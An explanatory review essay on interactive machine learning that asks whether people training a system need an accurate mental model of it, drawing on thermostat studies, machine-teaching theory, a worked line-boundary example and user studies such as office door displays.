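# Users' mental models of interactive machine learning systems and the quality of their feedback

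## Interactive machine learning, mental models and the claim that links them

In interactive machine learning, a person trains a system through quick, repeated exchanges. The system makes a prediction, the person reacts to it, the system updates, and the cycle repeats with new predictions. Many researchers hold that this works only if the person has a roughly correct idea of what the system has learned and how it will use the next correction. Psychologists call such an idea a mental model.

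### The loop

A junk mail filter is an everyday example of interactive machine learning. It is a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, and the category someone assigns to an item is the item's label. Suppose the filter puts a bookshop's message in the junk folder, but the mailbox's owner wants it and clicks "not junk", which supplies a label. The filter adjusts, and the bookshop's next message reaches the inbox. A week later the owner finds a dentist's reminder in the junk folder and corrects that too. Film and music services similarly adjust their suggestions when a customer likes or dislikes an item. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) suggests that these recommenders are perhaps the most familiar examples.

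Machine learning specialists usually train models much more slowly. They collect data, decide which features the model will use, choose an algorithm, tune it, examine the results and start again. People who know the subject can give feedback only between rounds. In one project that Amershi and colleagues describe, specialists clustered protein structures to build a taxonomy for biochemists. At meetings, the biochemists would object that two proteins did not belong together, or that a cluster was too small. The specialists would then adjust the settings and bring new clusters to the next meeting. Frustrated by this process, they eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many clusterings in one sitting.

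Interactive machine learning differs from the conventional process in how the model is updated. Amershi and colleagues describe its updates as rapid (the model changes immediately in response to the user), focused (only one aspect of it changes) and incremental (the change is small). Users can therefore, at least in principle, connect a change in the model's behaviour with the correction that caused it, which is harder after a long conventional cycle because the model may have changed in several ways at once.

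The phrase "interactive machine learning" goes back at least to *Interactive machine learning* by Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000), a report on letting users build classifiers. It is usually traced, though, to Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which brought the term to researchers who study how people use computers. Their program, Crayons, let a user paint over part of a photograph to mark some pixels as skin and others as background. It then trained a classifier on those pixels and showed how the classifier sorted the whole image. In the paper's example, the first classifier labelled too much of a hand as background, so the user painted more skin where it had failed. The next version labelled most of the hand as skin, but also some of the background, and another correction largely fixed that.

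Interactive machine learning needs faster training than specialists do, since they can put up with training that takes days. In a talk also titled *Interactive Machine Learning*, Olsen said that marking, training and seeing the result should together take four to five seconds for many problems. Olsen also observed that having a user in the loop changes the training data. Users of Crayons painted only the pixels that needed correcting, so the data recorded what they had noticed and thought worth fixing, which depends on their understanding.

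### Some terms

The learner is the system being taught, including its rule for updating its model from feedback. Features are the properties of an item that the learner can use, such as the words or sender of an email. Instance feedback is about a whole item ("this message is junk"), while feature feedback is about which features the learner should use ("ignore the word *offer*").

Training means adjusting the model until its outputs fit the labelled examples. A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in those examples and does worse on new data as a result. For example, if the only six junk messages in the training data all arrived on a Tuesday, a filter could come to treat Tuesday as a sign of junk. To detect overfitting, specialists hold back some labelled items, the test data, and score the model on those. People training a model interactively often have no test data. Fiebrink,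 Cook and Trueman (2011) note in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* that these users rely on their own assessment of how the model is doing to decide how to improve it.

Plain accuracy is a poor score when one category is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* has the example of a model that answers "no" every day for a century, misses all 25 of the days that called for a "yes", and is 99.93% accurate. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines two other measures. Precision is the share of flagged items that deserved the flag, and recall is the share of deserving items that got one. The formula is

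F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are junk, and a filter bins 30 of them along with 10 good ones. Its precision is 30/40, or 0.75, its recall is 30/50, or 0.6, and its F1 score is about 0.67. A filter that bins nothing would be 95% accurate on the same mail but have an F1 score of zero.

In active learning, the learner chooses which items it needs labelled, typically the ones it is least certain about, and a person just labels them as they come. The method is attractive because a learner that picks its own examples can reach higher accuracy with fewer labels (Settles, 2009, *Active Learning Literature Survey*).

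### Mental models

*Reasoning about possibilities* (Johnson-Laird and Ragni, 2024) traces the idea of mental models to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed that the mind builds small-scale models of reality and uses them to anticipate events and guide action. Craik's favourite example was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of shafts and gears that forecast tides but looked nothing like the earth, the moon or the sea.

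Johnson-Laird turned this into a general theory of reasoning. *Mental models and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, 2010) argues that people reason by simulating the possibilities that fit what they know, and that they make predictable mistakes because they prefer to consider just one. For example, many people who are told that Al is a blood relative of Ben, and Ben of Cath, conclude that Al is a blood relative of Cath. They picture a single line of descent and overlook the possibility that Al and Cath are Ben's parents.

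Researchers on computer use adopted a version of the concept based more on watching people handle devices. Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* describes people's models as incomplete, unstable and full of superstition, and says people have trouble "running" them in their heads. Norman watched experienced users work through arithmetic problems on pocket calculators. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, whether or not the machine needed clearing. One person would not use the memory at all for fear of wiping it. Norman was not much concerned by this, because he thought a mental model need not be accurate as long as it lets the person predict what the device will do. A few unnecessary key presses also take less effort than remembering how each calculator works.

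Unlike a calculator, an interactive machine learning system changes over time, partly because of what its user does. The user therefore needs a mental model of a changing system.

A mental model can be judged by how sound and how complete it is. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) takes these terms from logic and applies them to explanations. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it contains is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers all of the system. Someone who knows that a junk filter looks at the sender's address, but doesn't know that it also looks at the text, has a sound but incomplete mental model. Someone who thinks the filter looks at the time of day, when it does not, has an unsound one.

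The other distinction is between functional and structural models. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) define a functional model as knowing how to use a system but not how it works in detail, and a structural model as knowing how and why it works. They argue that a structural model is useful when something goes wrong; for example, knowing how to use a computer does not help someone fix one that will not switch on.

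### Kempton's thermostats

The classic case of a wrong mental model affecting behaviour involves the home thermostat, a much simpler machine. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and found two theories of how the thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to hold it at the setting. The furnace runs at one speed, so turning the dial far past the temperature you want will not heat the room faster. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, and turning it further makes more heat flow. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially correct, and the valve theory wrong.

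Bill, a well-educated man in his thirties, compared the thermostat dial to a car's gas pedal. If the house was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down again. He sometimes held back because of what he called a Calvinist feeling that this was sinful. At those times he acted just like a person with the correct theory, so inferring people's beliefs from their behaviour can be misleading.

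Kempton also had automatic records of thermostat settings from 26 townhouses in New Jersey. In one house the setting changed when people got up, went out, ate or went to bed. In another it changed at least hourly whenever somebody seemed to be awake, and over two years it ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Kempton attributed the second pattern to the valve theory. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody had interviewed those households, and Kempton concedes that a domestic quarrel about the temperature could produce the same pattern. The estimate that 25% to 50% of Americans hold at least part of the valve theory is also based on a few small samples, one of them Welsh.

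Kempton concluded that the valve theory often leads people to good decisions, although his study is usually cited to show the harm of misunderstanding. People who hold the theory turn the heating up in colder weather, which is right in many houses because some rooms lose heat faster than the thermostat registers. They also correctly expect a higher setting to burn more fuel, and so expect to save money by turning the heating down at night. One woman's husband, reasoning from the feedback theory, had convinced himself that this saves nothing because the furnace would have to reheat everything in the morning. The main drawback of the valve theory was a lot of needless fiddling with the dial, plus some wasted fuel if people forgot to turn it back down.

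But a thermostat does not learn, so Bill could turn the dial for the wrong reason every evening for years without changing how it responds. When someone corrects a machine learning system for the wrong reason, the correction goes into the model and affects later predictions, including ones the person never looks at.

### The claim and its parts

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) make a strong claim about user understanding in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*. They write that users shape how the model makes decisions, so they need a correct mental model of it, and that "uninformed feedback risks wasting annotation effort and ultimately compromising model quality". The paper surveys systems that explain themselves to the people who train them, such as EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows its reasons and accepts corrections to them. The claim appears near the start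 as a premise, without measurements to support it.

The premise contains three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Sounder mental models produce better feedback.
2. Better feedback produces a better learner.
3. Uninformed feedback wastes effort or does harm.

The claim that better mental models lead to better feedback is about people, and testing it means measuring what users believe separately from what they do. Whether better feedback then improves the learner depends largely on the algorithm. Even good feedback can fail to help, because the learner may give a sensible correction too little weight, or so much that it overfits to a few remarks. An experiment that measures only users' understanding and the learner's final accuracy will not show whether understanding improved the feedback or whether the feedback improved the learner.

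Uninformed feedback can waste effort or do harm. The effort is wasted if the learner ends up no better than it would have been without the feedback, and the feedback is harmful if the learner ends up worse. To show harm, an experimenter needs to know how the learner would have done without the feedback. Even a user with a perfect mental model can give bad feedback, for example by clicking the wrong button when tired. Tegen, Davidsson and Persson point out that the usual assumption that users are always correct typically fails in practice, and that this matters especially when the user's mental workload is high.

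"Correct mental model" is also ambiguous, because a user can be wrong about a learner in several ways. The junk filter's owner may believe that it uses the sender to classify a message when it uses the words. Or the owner may know that it uses the words but be wrong about what it will learn from a particular click. Marking a shop's newsletter as junk to get rid of that shop may teach the filter that *order* and *delivery* are signs of junk, and then receipts from other shops start to disappear.

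The owner may also be wrong about whether and when the filter updates. If it retrains overnight, a person who expects an instant change may keep making the same correction or decide that corrections are useless. If it never retrains, all the corrections are wasted. Such beliefs can come from other products. Google PAIR's *Mental Models*, a guide for designers, notes that streaming services that adapt to their users can lead people to expect the same elsewhere. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, want film recommenders to tell users whether their feedback takes effect immediately or after a delay, and what a "like" changes, such as whether it brings more films of the same genre or with the same actors.

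Sokol and Flach nevertheless write that a structural model would be ideal for users but a functional one often suffices. Teso and colleagues repeat the point in their survey, so even advocates of the strong claim concede this weaker view. The weaker view is plausible because, if the model updates immediately and in small steps, a user can try something, see what happens and undo the damage. Amershi and colleagues say that this kind of trial and error lets people with little or no expertise steer a learner. The people in Kempton's study who held the valve theory kept their houses warm in much the same way.

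Teso and colleagues argue that a user who only observes a model's behaviour can reconstruct its logic approximately at best, and will struggle to predict which feedback would improve it. They consider active learning worse in this respect because it doesn't show the user what the model has learned or how an answer affected it. This matters more when users often have to work out why something went wrong. With most devices they only have to do so occasionally, but people who train a model by correcting it deal with its mistakes much of the time. Kulesza and colleagues expect a functional mental model to fall short in this situation.

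## Teaching a boundary on a line, and what a teacher gains by knowing the learner

A small made-up task shows how much a teacher can gain by understanding the learner. It has 1,024 items on a line, numbered 0 to 1023. Those below 300 are negative and the rest are positive. The teacher knows this and wants the learner to classify every item correctly after as few labels as possible.

Suppose a "midpoint learner" puts its boundary halfway between the highest item labelled negative and the lowest item labelled positive, and treats everything at or above the boundary as positive. A teacher who knows this rule would label 299 as negative and 300 as positive. The learner would then put its boundary at 299.5 and classify every item correctly.

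With active learning, the same result takes ten labels. The learner first queries 512, the middle item, which is positive, so the boundary must be lower. It then queries 256, 384, 320, 288, 304, 296, 300, 298 and 299, halving the remaining range each time. Someone who labels items at random needs about 683 labels on average to reach both 299 and 300. Far fewer random labels are enough if a few mistakes don't matter, since after 100 of them the midpoint learner typically misclassifies only about five items.

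*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) makes the same comparison for a continuous line. Placing the boundary to within a thousandth of the line's length takes on the order of 1,000 labels if the points are chosen at random, about ten if the learner chooses them, and two if a teacher does. The teacher needs only two labels however precise the boundary has to be.

### Teaching dimension and machine teaching

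The number two here is a teaching dimension, an idea that Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns, among others, introduced in the 1990s. A learner has a class of possible rules, such as all boundaries on the line. A teaching set for the correct rule is a set of labelled examples that fits this rule and no other in the class. The teaching dimension of a rule is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest among its rules. Most boundaries on a line need two examples. If every item is positive, one is enough, because labelling item 0 positive implies that the rest are positive too.

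The definition assumes that the teacher knows which rules the learner considers. It also assumes a consistent learner, meaning one that never contradicts a label it has received. Machine teaching, the field that grew out of this work, covers other learners too. Zhu and colleagues define its problem as choosing training data *D* to minimise

teaching risk(*M*) + *w* × teaching cost(*D*), where *M* is the model the learner builds from *D*.

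The risk measures how far *M* is from what the teacher wanted, the cost measures the effort of teaching, and *w* sets the weight given to that effort. To solve this problem, the teacher has to work out which model the learner will build from any given data, so the teacher needs a mental model of the learner's update rule.

Zhu and colleagues show how a small error in that mental model can lead a teacher to choose the wrong example. Suppose a teacher wants a learner to fit a straight line through the origin with slope 1. The learner uses ridge regression, which shrinks its estimates towards zero, so from one example (*x*, *y*) it learns the slope *xy*/(*x*² + λ), where λ sets the amount of shrinkage. A teacher who believes that λ is 1 compensates by giving the example (1, 2), which would produce a slope of 1. But if λ is really 2, the learner gets a slope of 2/3. The teacher needed to give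 (1, 3), which is even further from the intended line.

### The same labels, two learners

In the line example, a teacher who knows nothing about the learner might start with the clearest examples, labelling 0 negative and 1023 positive. The midpoint learner then puts its boundary at 511.5 and gets 212 items wrong (300 to 511), or 20.7%. Once the teacher adds 299 and 300, the learner makes no more mistakes.

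An averaging learner given the same four labels puts the boundary halfway between the average position of its negative examples and the average position of its positive ones. The negatives average 149.5 and the positives 661.5, so the boundary moves only to 405.5, and the learner still misclassifies 106 items (10.4%).

| Items labelled | Midpoint learner: boundary | Items wrong | Averaging learner: boundary | Items wrong |
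|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1023 | 511.5 | 212 | 511.5 | 212 |
| 0, 1023, 300 | 150 | 150 | 330.75 | 31 |
| 0, 1023, 299, 300 | 299.5 | 0 | 405.5 | 106 |
| 0, 1023, 385, 388 | 192.5 | 107 | 299.33 | 0 |
| 299, 300 | 299.5 | 0 | 299.5 | 0 |

With items 0, 300 and 1023 labelled, the averaging learner gets 31 items wrong. Correctly labelling 299 as well increases that to 106, because it raises the average of the negatives and therefore the boundary. For the midpoint learner, the same label removes every remaining mistake. So a correct label can make a learner less accurate, and the teacher cannot predict this from the items alone.

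After the bad start with 0 and 1023, two more labels can still correct the averaging learner, for example 385 and 388, both positive. Nobody would choose these without knowing that the learner averages, and they leave the midpoint learner with 107 mistakes. On their own, 299 and 300 would have taught either learner perfectly. The two extreme examples caused the trouble because the averaging learner keeps counting them, while the midpoint learner ignores them once it has closer ones.

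The example is contrived, since the averaging learner is so crude that it gets item 300 wrong even after the teacher has labelled it. But the teacher's ignorance of the learner does far more harm here than the eight-label difference between a well-informed teacher and active learning.

### Teachers who do not know the learner

In *Teaching a black-box learner*, Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019) analyze how much worse teaching can be, in general, when the teacher does not know which class of rules a consistent learner uses. They first consider an "oblivious" teacher, who prepares all the examples beforehand without seeing how the learner responds.

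Their first theorem uses items with *k* numerical features. An item's features are either all positive or all negative, and that decides its label. The learner puts a threshold on a single feature, but the teacher does not know which one. With three features, the positive items are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the negative items are the same with minus signs. If the teacher leaves out (2, 1, 3) and the learner uses the second feature, the positive items it has seen have a 2 and a 3 there, so it may set its threshold at 1.5 and reject the missing item. The same thing can happen with any item the teacher omits. A teacher who doesn't know the feature must therefore label all 2*k* items, while one who knows it needs only two examples.

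This failure can occur even when the learner and the teacher describe the items in the same way. In the second theorem, every item is negative under the correct rule, but each possible learner might wrongly treat one item in its own part of the collection as positive. If the collection has *k* equal parts and the teacher doesn't know which one applies, the teacher again has to label every item, which is *k* times as many labels as an informed teacher would need.

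Dasgupta and colleagues make teaching interactive by letting the teacher test the learner's current model between examples. In their procedure, each item starts with a small weight and a randomly drawn limit. The teacher tests the learner on all the items, then keeps doubling the weights of those it got wrong until those weights add up to at least 1. An item becomes a teaching example when its weight passes its limit, so the items the learner keeps getting wrong are the most likely to be chosen. The teacher repeats this until the learner makes no mistakes.

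Let *t* be the size of the smallest teaching set, |*X*| the number of items and |*H*| the number of rules the learner considers. The third theorem holds for any δ between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the procedure ends within *t* log(2|*X*|) rounds, and the expected number of teaching examples is at most

(1 + *t* log₂(2|*X*|)) × (ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

For the line of 1,024 items, with δ at 0.05, this comes to about 228, which is well below 1,024 but far more than two. The figure is a guarantee rather than a forecast.

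*Teaching a black-box learner* also describes a procedure that needs fewer examples if the learner can report when it is unsure. The teacher goes through the items in random order and labels an item only if the rules consistent with the labels so far would give it different labels. The expected number of examples is then of order θ(log² |*X*| + log |*X*| log |*H*|), where θ, the disagreement coefficient, measures how widely nearly correct rules differ in their mistakes. For a boundary on a line, θ is 2. A direct count for the 1,024 items gives about 13 labels on average, close to the number active learning needs.

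Dasgupta and colleagues prove that a teacher who knows nothing about the learner's rules must either test the learner on each item or label that item, since the learner could be wrong about any item left untested. They conclude that their main procedure suits machine learners better than human ones. A machine can easily answer all the test questions, but a human teacher would find it tedious to check the answers. The owner of a junk filter, for example, would have to read the whole junk folder and the whole inbox after each round of corrections.

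These guarantees don't cover the averaging learner, because it is not consistent, but checking still helps. Suppose the boundary is stuck at 405.5, and the teacher corrects the wrong item nearest to it, 405, then checks again and repeats. The number of mistakes falls from 106 to 63, 36, 18 and then 4, but the fifth correction overshoots and leaves 7. A teacher who watches the results and stops in time gets a nearly perfect learner without knowing how it works.

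### Which misunderstandings matter most

Real teachers usually know something about the learner, and some of it is wrong. Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge*, compare different kinds of error in that knowledge. They have in mind a computer tutor teaching a person, but the mathematics also applies when a person teaches a computer.

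The learner keeps a score for every candidate rule. When an example contradicts a rule, the learner multiplies that rule's score by 1 − η, where η is the learning rate. It acts on a rule chosen at random, with probability proportional to the rule's score. The teacher chooses the examples in advance, looking for the smallest set that should bring the learner's expected error down to a target ε.

The teacher may be wrong about what the learner initially believes. If the teacher's estimate of every starting score is between 1 − δ₁ and 1 + δ₂ times the true score, the learner's final error is at most ε(1 + δ₂)/(1 − δ₁), and the teacher needs no more examples than an informed teacher would for the stricter target ε(1 − δ₁)/(1 + δ₂). When estimates are off by up to half in either direction, the final error is therefore at most three times the target ε, which is tolerable if the target was one in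 a thousand.

Errors about the learning rate have no such limit. Devidze and colleagues prove that, for any target error and any size of misjudgement, there are problems where the learner ends up with an error of at least 1/2, no better than tossing a coin. There are also problems where the teacher uses at least as many examples as an informed teacher would need for a target error arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if η is 0.9, three contradictions cut a wrong rule's score to a thousandth of what it was. A teacher who believes η is 0.9 stops after three, but if η is really 0.5, the score is still an eighth of what it was.

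The teacher may also misperceive the features the learner uses. Here the damage is bounded, but only under further conditions. No item's features, as the teacher sees them, may be further than δ₁ from the learner's version, and the teacher's estimate of each rule's error may be off by at most δ₂. The problem must also be smooth, so that shifting a set of items by a distance δ₁ changes at most λδ₁ of the labels that any rule gives them. If η is below 1 and some rule fits the data perfectly as the teacher sees it, the learner's error is at most

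(ε*Q*max + δ₂) / (*Q*\*(1 − η)^(λδ₁)),

where *Q*max is the highest starting score of any rule and *Q*\* is the starting score of the correct one. Devidze and colleagues prove a similar bound for a teacher who has labels for only a sample of the items.

This is compatible with the result that a teacher who doesn't know which feature the learner uses has to label everything, because the errors differ in size. Seeing the features slightly blurred is a much smaller mistake than thinking a junk filter uses the sender when it uses the words. Dasgupta and colleagues also built their items to be as awkward as possible, whereas Devidze and colleagues rule out such arrangements with the smoothness condition.

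In simulations with 160 pictures of moths and butterflies and 67 candidate rules, the results followed the theorems. Teaching still worked when the teacher misjudged the starting scores, saw only some of the labels or saw the features with noise. Overestimating the learning rate could leave the learner with a high error, and underestimating it could make the teaching set very large. Stopping at the wrong time caused most of the failure, and choosing poor examples caused much less. Devidze and colleagues therefore suggest that the teacher measure the learner's actual progress to decide when to stop.

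Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) had already tried a version of this in *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*. Their teacher and learner use different features, and the teacher cannot fully observe the learner's model, so it gives the learner "exams" to estimate its state. They prove that the learner converges faster with this teacher than without one. All this supports the weaker view of mental models, in which a user can get by without knowing how a system works, but only for teachers who test widely and interpret the results correctly.

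### How people choose their examples

People who have never studied the learner rarely start with examples at the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand (*How Do Humans Teach*). Each participant first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and marked each one as graspable or not. They then held up cards for the robot and told it the labels, using as few cards as they thought necessary.

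Twenty people began with the most graspable object and six with the least graspable. The other five began elsewhere, but none of them started in or near the region where their own labels changed. The average lesson had about eight cards. Many people worked inwards from both ends, many others went along the ruler from one side to the other, and three showed only graspable objects. When the researchers asked why they hadn't started near the boundary, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples.

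On the line of 1,024 items this habit produces the 212 mistakes, but Khan and colleagues argue that it is sensible if the learner might be paying attention to the wrong feature. Everyday objects have many features, so a pupil who sees a toothbrush and a sofa could decide that colour is the one that matters. The learner in their model considers one feature at a time and picks at random among all the rules that fit the examples. Even a badly placed threshold on the relevant feature is usually better than a rule about an irrelevant one, which is right only half the time. Two extreme examples leave many possible thresholds on the relevant feature, which makes the learner more likely to pick one of them.

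With the relevant feature on a scale from 0 to 1 and the true boundary at 0.5, the best first pair of examples is at *a* and 1 − *a*, where

*a* = (√(*c*² + 2*c*) − *c* + 1)/2

and *c* is the total room left for rules about irrelevant features. If there are no irrelevant features, *c* is 0 and both examples belong at the boundary. With ten features *c* averages 3 and *a* is 0.94, and with a hundred features *a* is 0.99. As the lesson continues, coincidences in the irrelevant features become rarer, and the teacher should move towards the boundary.

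So people may be teaching well for a learner that resembles a child and badly for one that already knows which feature matters. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. Khan and colleagues devised the model after seeing the results, and they left for later work the test of whether people start at the boundary when the objects have no irrelevant features. The robot also did not learn, and its only response was to follow movement with its gaze, so participants had no chance to discover that extreme examples weren't working.

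*Do Machine Teachers Dream of Algorithms?*, by Ramos, Ng and colleagues, looked more directly at what people assume. In two exploratory studies at Microsoft, the "learner" was a researcher playing a machine. Twenty people spent 45 minutes each teaching it to tag documents as business, food or both. Others taught it to pick out things in pictures, such as a person riding a bicycle. The researchers told the document teachers not to worry about how the learner worked.

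They formed theories about it anyway. Many thought it followed rules, and gave it instructions such as to look for food words in the title first. Many assumed that a clue could belong to only one tag, although they knew that a document could have both, so some dismissed *money* as too general to be useful. People also wanted to mark some clues as stronger than others, and chose their examples carefully. Nobody explicitly distinguished the model that makes predictions from the process that updates it. That was the distinction that mattered on the line of items, because after the first two labels the midpoint learner and the averaging learner have the same boundary, and so make the same predictions, but have different update rules.

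Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred these beliefs from people's behavior rather than measuring them directly. The participants were also talking to a human, which may have encouraged them to explain in rules. The studies show that people will form their own mental model if they aren't given one, but not how much worse the resulting feedback is.

### Telling people how to teach

A designer can give people a recipe for teaching the learner instead of explaining the learner to them. Maya Cakmak and Andrea Thomaz tried this in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, with concepts that require several features at once. A "house", for example, is a pink triangle on top of a square of any colour, and both pieces can be any size. Three of the six features matter. The best possible lesson has five examples. The teacher shows a house, then another with all the irrelevant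 features changed, and then three things that are not houses, each with a different essential feature changed.

Without instructions, 22 of 24 people sensibly began with a house, but only two ever gave an example that changed all the irrelevant features at once. Six taught the concept completely. In a second experiment, ten people received the recipe before teaching a new concept, and ten others were asked only to use as few examples as possible. Over the first five examples, the robot's average F1 score was 0.72 with the recipe and 0.52 without it, compared with 0.82 for a perfect lesson. But only one of the ten people with the recipe finished in five examples, and only three taught the concept completely. Eight of the 20 had taught their first concept completely without instructions. Many people given the recipe kept changing the same essential feature instead of moving on to the next.

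*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2014) reports a larger online study, which used cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features. Of the 80 people who taught in their own way, 17 gave the learner enough to identify the concept, compared with 41 of the 80 who had a recipe. When a perfect lesson would have ended, the learner's accuracy averaged 0.39 without the recipe and 0.82 with it. Only 17 people followed the recipe perfectly, although 57 said they had no problems with it.

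This is good evidence that feedback can improve a great deal without an explanation of the learner, and it counts against the strong claim that users themselves need a correct mental model. Somebody still needs one, because the recipe works only for the type of learner it was written for. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the learner could supply the recipe itself, for instance with an instruction to teach a boundary at 0.3 by showing a negative example at 0.29 and a positive one at 0.31.

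Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Mixed-Initiative Active Learning*, divide the work between the person and the learner. People are good at changing all the irrelevant features together, which a learner can't do safely because it hasn't yet identified them, but they have trouble keeping track of the essential features one by one, which a learner does easily. So the person gives the first two examples and the learner asks for the rest. All ten people who taught this way conveyed the complete concept, in lessons at or near the shortest possible length. The learner asked a question only when the person pressed a button marked "Any questions?", because Cakmak and Thomaz had found earlier that a constant stream of questions annoyed people and left them with a worse idea of what the learner had learned.

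## An office door display, and what people learn about a system by using it

Most people who use a learning system aren't told how to teach it or how it works, so they learn what they can by using it. In *How it Works*, Tullio, Dey and colleagues (2007) studied this kind of learning over six weeks with eight office workers in a university's human resources department who knew nothing about programming or machine learning. Screens outside their managers' offices showed a prediction of whether the manager could be interrupted, and the researchers repeatedly asked the workers how they thought the predictions were made.

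### The door displays

During the three months before the screens went up, each of the four managers reported once an hour how interruptible they were. Meanwhile, software on their computers recorded typing and mouse use, window activity, nearby wireless access points and sound. It turned these records into many possible features, kept the most useful ones and fitted a separate statistical model to each manager's answers.

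Tullio and colleagues estimated the models' accuracy at 93.8% to 98.2% using cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on most of the data and testing on the rest until every item has been tested once. These figures probably overstate the models' accuracy, because they are based on only 58 to 163 answers per manager and some of the features reflected quirks in one person's data that were unlikely to hold more generally. Visitors agreed with the screen in only eight of 15 follow-up emails about their visits to a manager. Twice the manager had gone out and the screen still showed them as available, because the system could not detect whether anyone was in the room.

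The software could have kept learning, but the researchers froze each manager's model after training. Otherwise the models would have kept changing, perhaps at different rates, and the researchers would have had nothing fixed to compare the workers' beliefs with.

Each screen showed a colour from red (very uninterruptible) to green (very interruptible), with yellow in the middle for when the model was unsure. The screens in one building showed only the colour, while those in the other also listed up to three features that contributed most to the current prediction, such as "talking detected". The researchers interviewed each worker once before the screens went up and four times afterwards, about a week apart. They asked what the system sensed, which inputs mattered most, how the system turned those inputs into a prediction, and how this fitted with what the worker had seen.

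### What it sensed and how it reasoned

Before the study, the workers judged whether to interrupt by looking at the manager's door and listening for voices, and some also checked the online calendar. They most often guessed that the system used the calendar, talking, and keyboard and mouse activity. Talking did matter for all four managers, and typing or mouse use did for three, but the system never used anyone's calendar.

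Over the weeks, the workers named fewer sensors, and a larger share of those they named were correct. The share rose only because they dropped some wrong guesses. The average number of correct sensors they named barely changed, from 2.1 in the first week to 2.0 in the last.

Their reasons for dropping a sensor were not always good. One person ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother" and happened to be right. Another had a conversation in her manager's office, noticed no change on the screen afterwards, and wrongly decided that the system did not use sound. Her experiment was sensible, but when a model combines several inputs, changing one may not change the result.

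Beliefs about how the system reasoned hardly changed. Two people thought it worked through a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the manager was on the phone and whether there were voices in the room. Two thought it first recognised what the manager was doing and then looked up how important that activity was, with extra rules for special cases. Three were closer to the truth, believing that the system compared current activity with statistics from the training period. The eighth believed that the manager set the colour by hand from inside the office. When the interviewer asked why the screen might be red when the manager was free, this person suggested that the manager had finished what she was doing but hadn't yet pressed the key.

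People made small changes to their theories, adding or removing inputs or adding a condition to explain something odd. One person who saw a screen fluctuate between colours decided that the system had a "confused" state.

Showing the features made little difference. The workers who saw them were no better at naming sensors, and if they learned of a new one from the screen, they had usually forgotten it by the following week. Two of the three people with the most accurate theory had seen only the colours. The person who believed in manual control had seen the features throughout, and thought they were there to justify the manager's choice. With four people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. Still, it is not surprising that the list of features didn't change people's theories, because a list of inputs is compatible with almost any theory of how the system uses them.

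### Why a theory survives contrary evidence

Tullio and colleagues considered an explanation from Neville Moray, who studied the operators of complex systems. Moray proposed that operators build a reduced mental model, which merges several inputs into a single concept and still accounts for most of what they see. In the office, for example, "working at the computer" might combine typing, mouse use and open windows.

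*A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* expresses this idea mathematically, treating the operator's beliefs about cause and effect as a many-to-one map of the real system. Errors arise if the operator connects the causes wrongly, or if the system changes so much that the map no longer fits. They also arise when the operator reasons backwards from effect to cause, since the operator cannot tell from "working at the computer" which of the three inputs turned the screen red.

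A reduced model can become ingrained after long use. When something unexpected happens, the operator tries to fit it into the existing model instead of rethinking the model, a habit known as cognitive lockup. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, describe this in the teams that handled several major accidents, including Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. People's first assessment is usually reasonable given what they know at the time, but they miss, discount or explain away later evidence against it. Poor feedback about what the system is doing often contributes, and it usually takes somebody with a fresh point of view to get them to reconsider. The office workers seldom had that help, because they rarely discussed the screens with one another, and some worried that doing so would be cheating.

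Lockup may be the wrong explanation here, though. Moray was describing experts who had good reason to trust their models, while several of the office workers said they had little confidence in theirs. Tullio and colleagues suggest instead that the feedback was too low-level. Even the fuller screen didn't show how the system combined its inputs or what role the training period played. Their explanation is plausible but untested. Unsound mental models also persisted among users of AuPair, a music recommender.

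The study has other limits besides its size. People completed only 43 surveys at the doors, 29 of them in the first two weeks. They reported relying on the screen in only nine of the surveys. They could still look at the door and listen, so they had little need to work out what the screen was doing. The researchers think their interviews were reliable because the theories stayed stable, but explaining a theory to the same people every week may also make it harder to abandon.

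More importantly for interactive machine learning, the workers could not correct the predictions, and the frozen models would not have learned from corrections anyway. The study therefore cannot show whether a wrong theory leads to worse feedback. Someone who thought the manager chose the colour, for example, might complain to the manager instead of correcting the system.

### Musicians who tested their models

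In the three studies by Fiebrink and colleagues, people learned much more from using the system. Their software, the Wekinator, lets a musician record gestures, pair each with a sound or a label, and train a model on them. The musician then moves and hears or sees what the model does. Seven composers worked with it for ten weeks, 21 students used it for a course assignment, and a professional cellist used it to recognise bow strokes from sensors on the bow. Retraining usually took a few seconds at most. The software gave no hints about machine learning, so people had to learn from the results how their examples affected the model.

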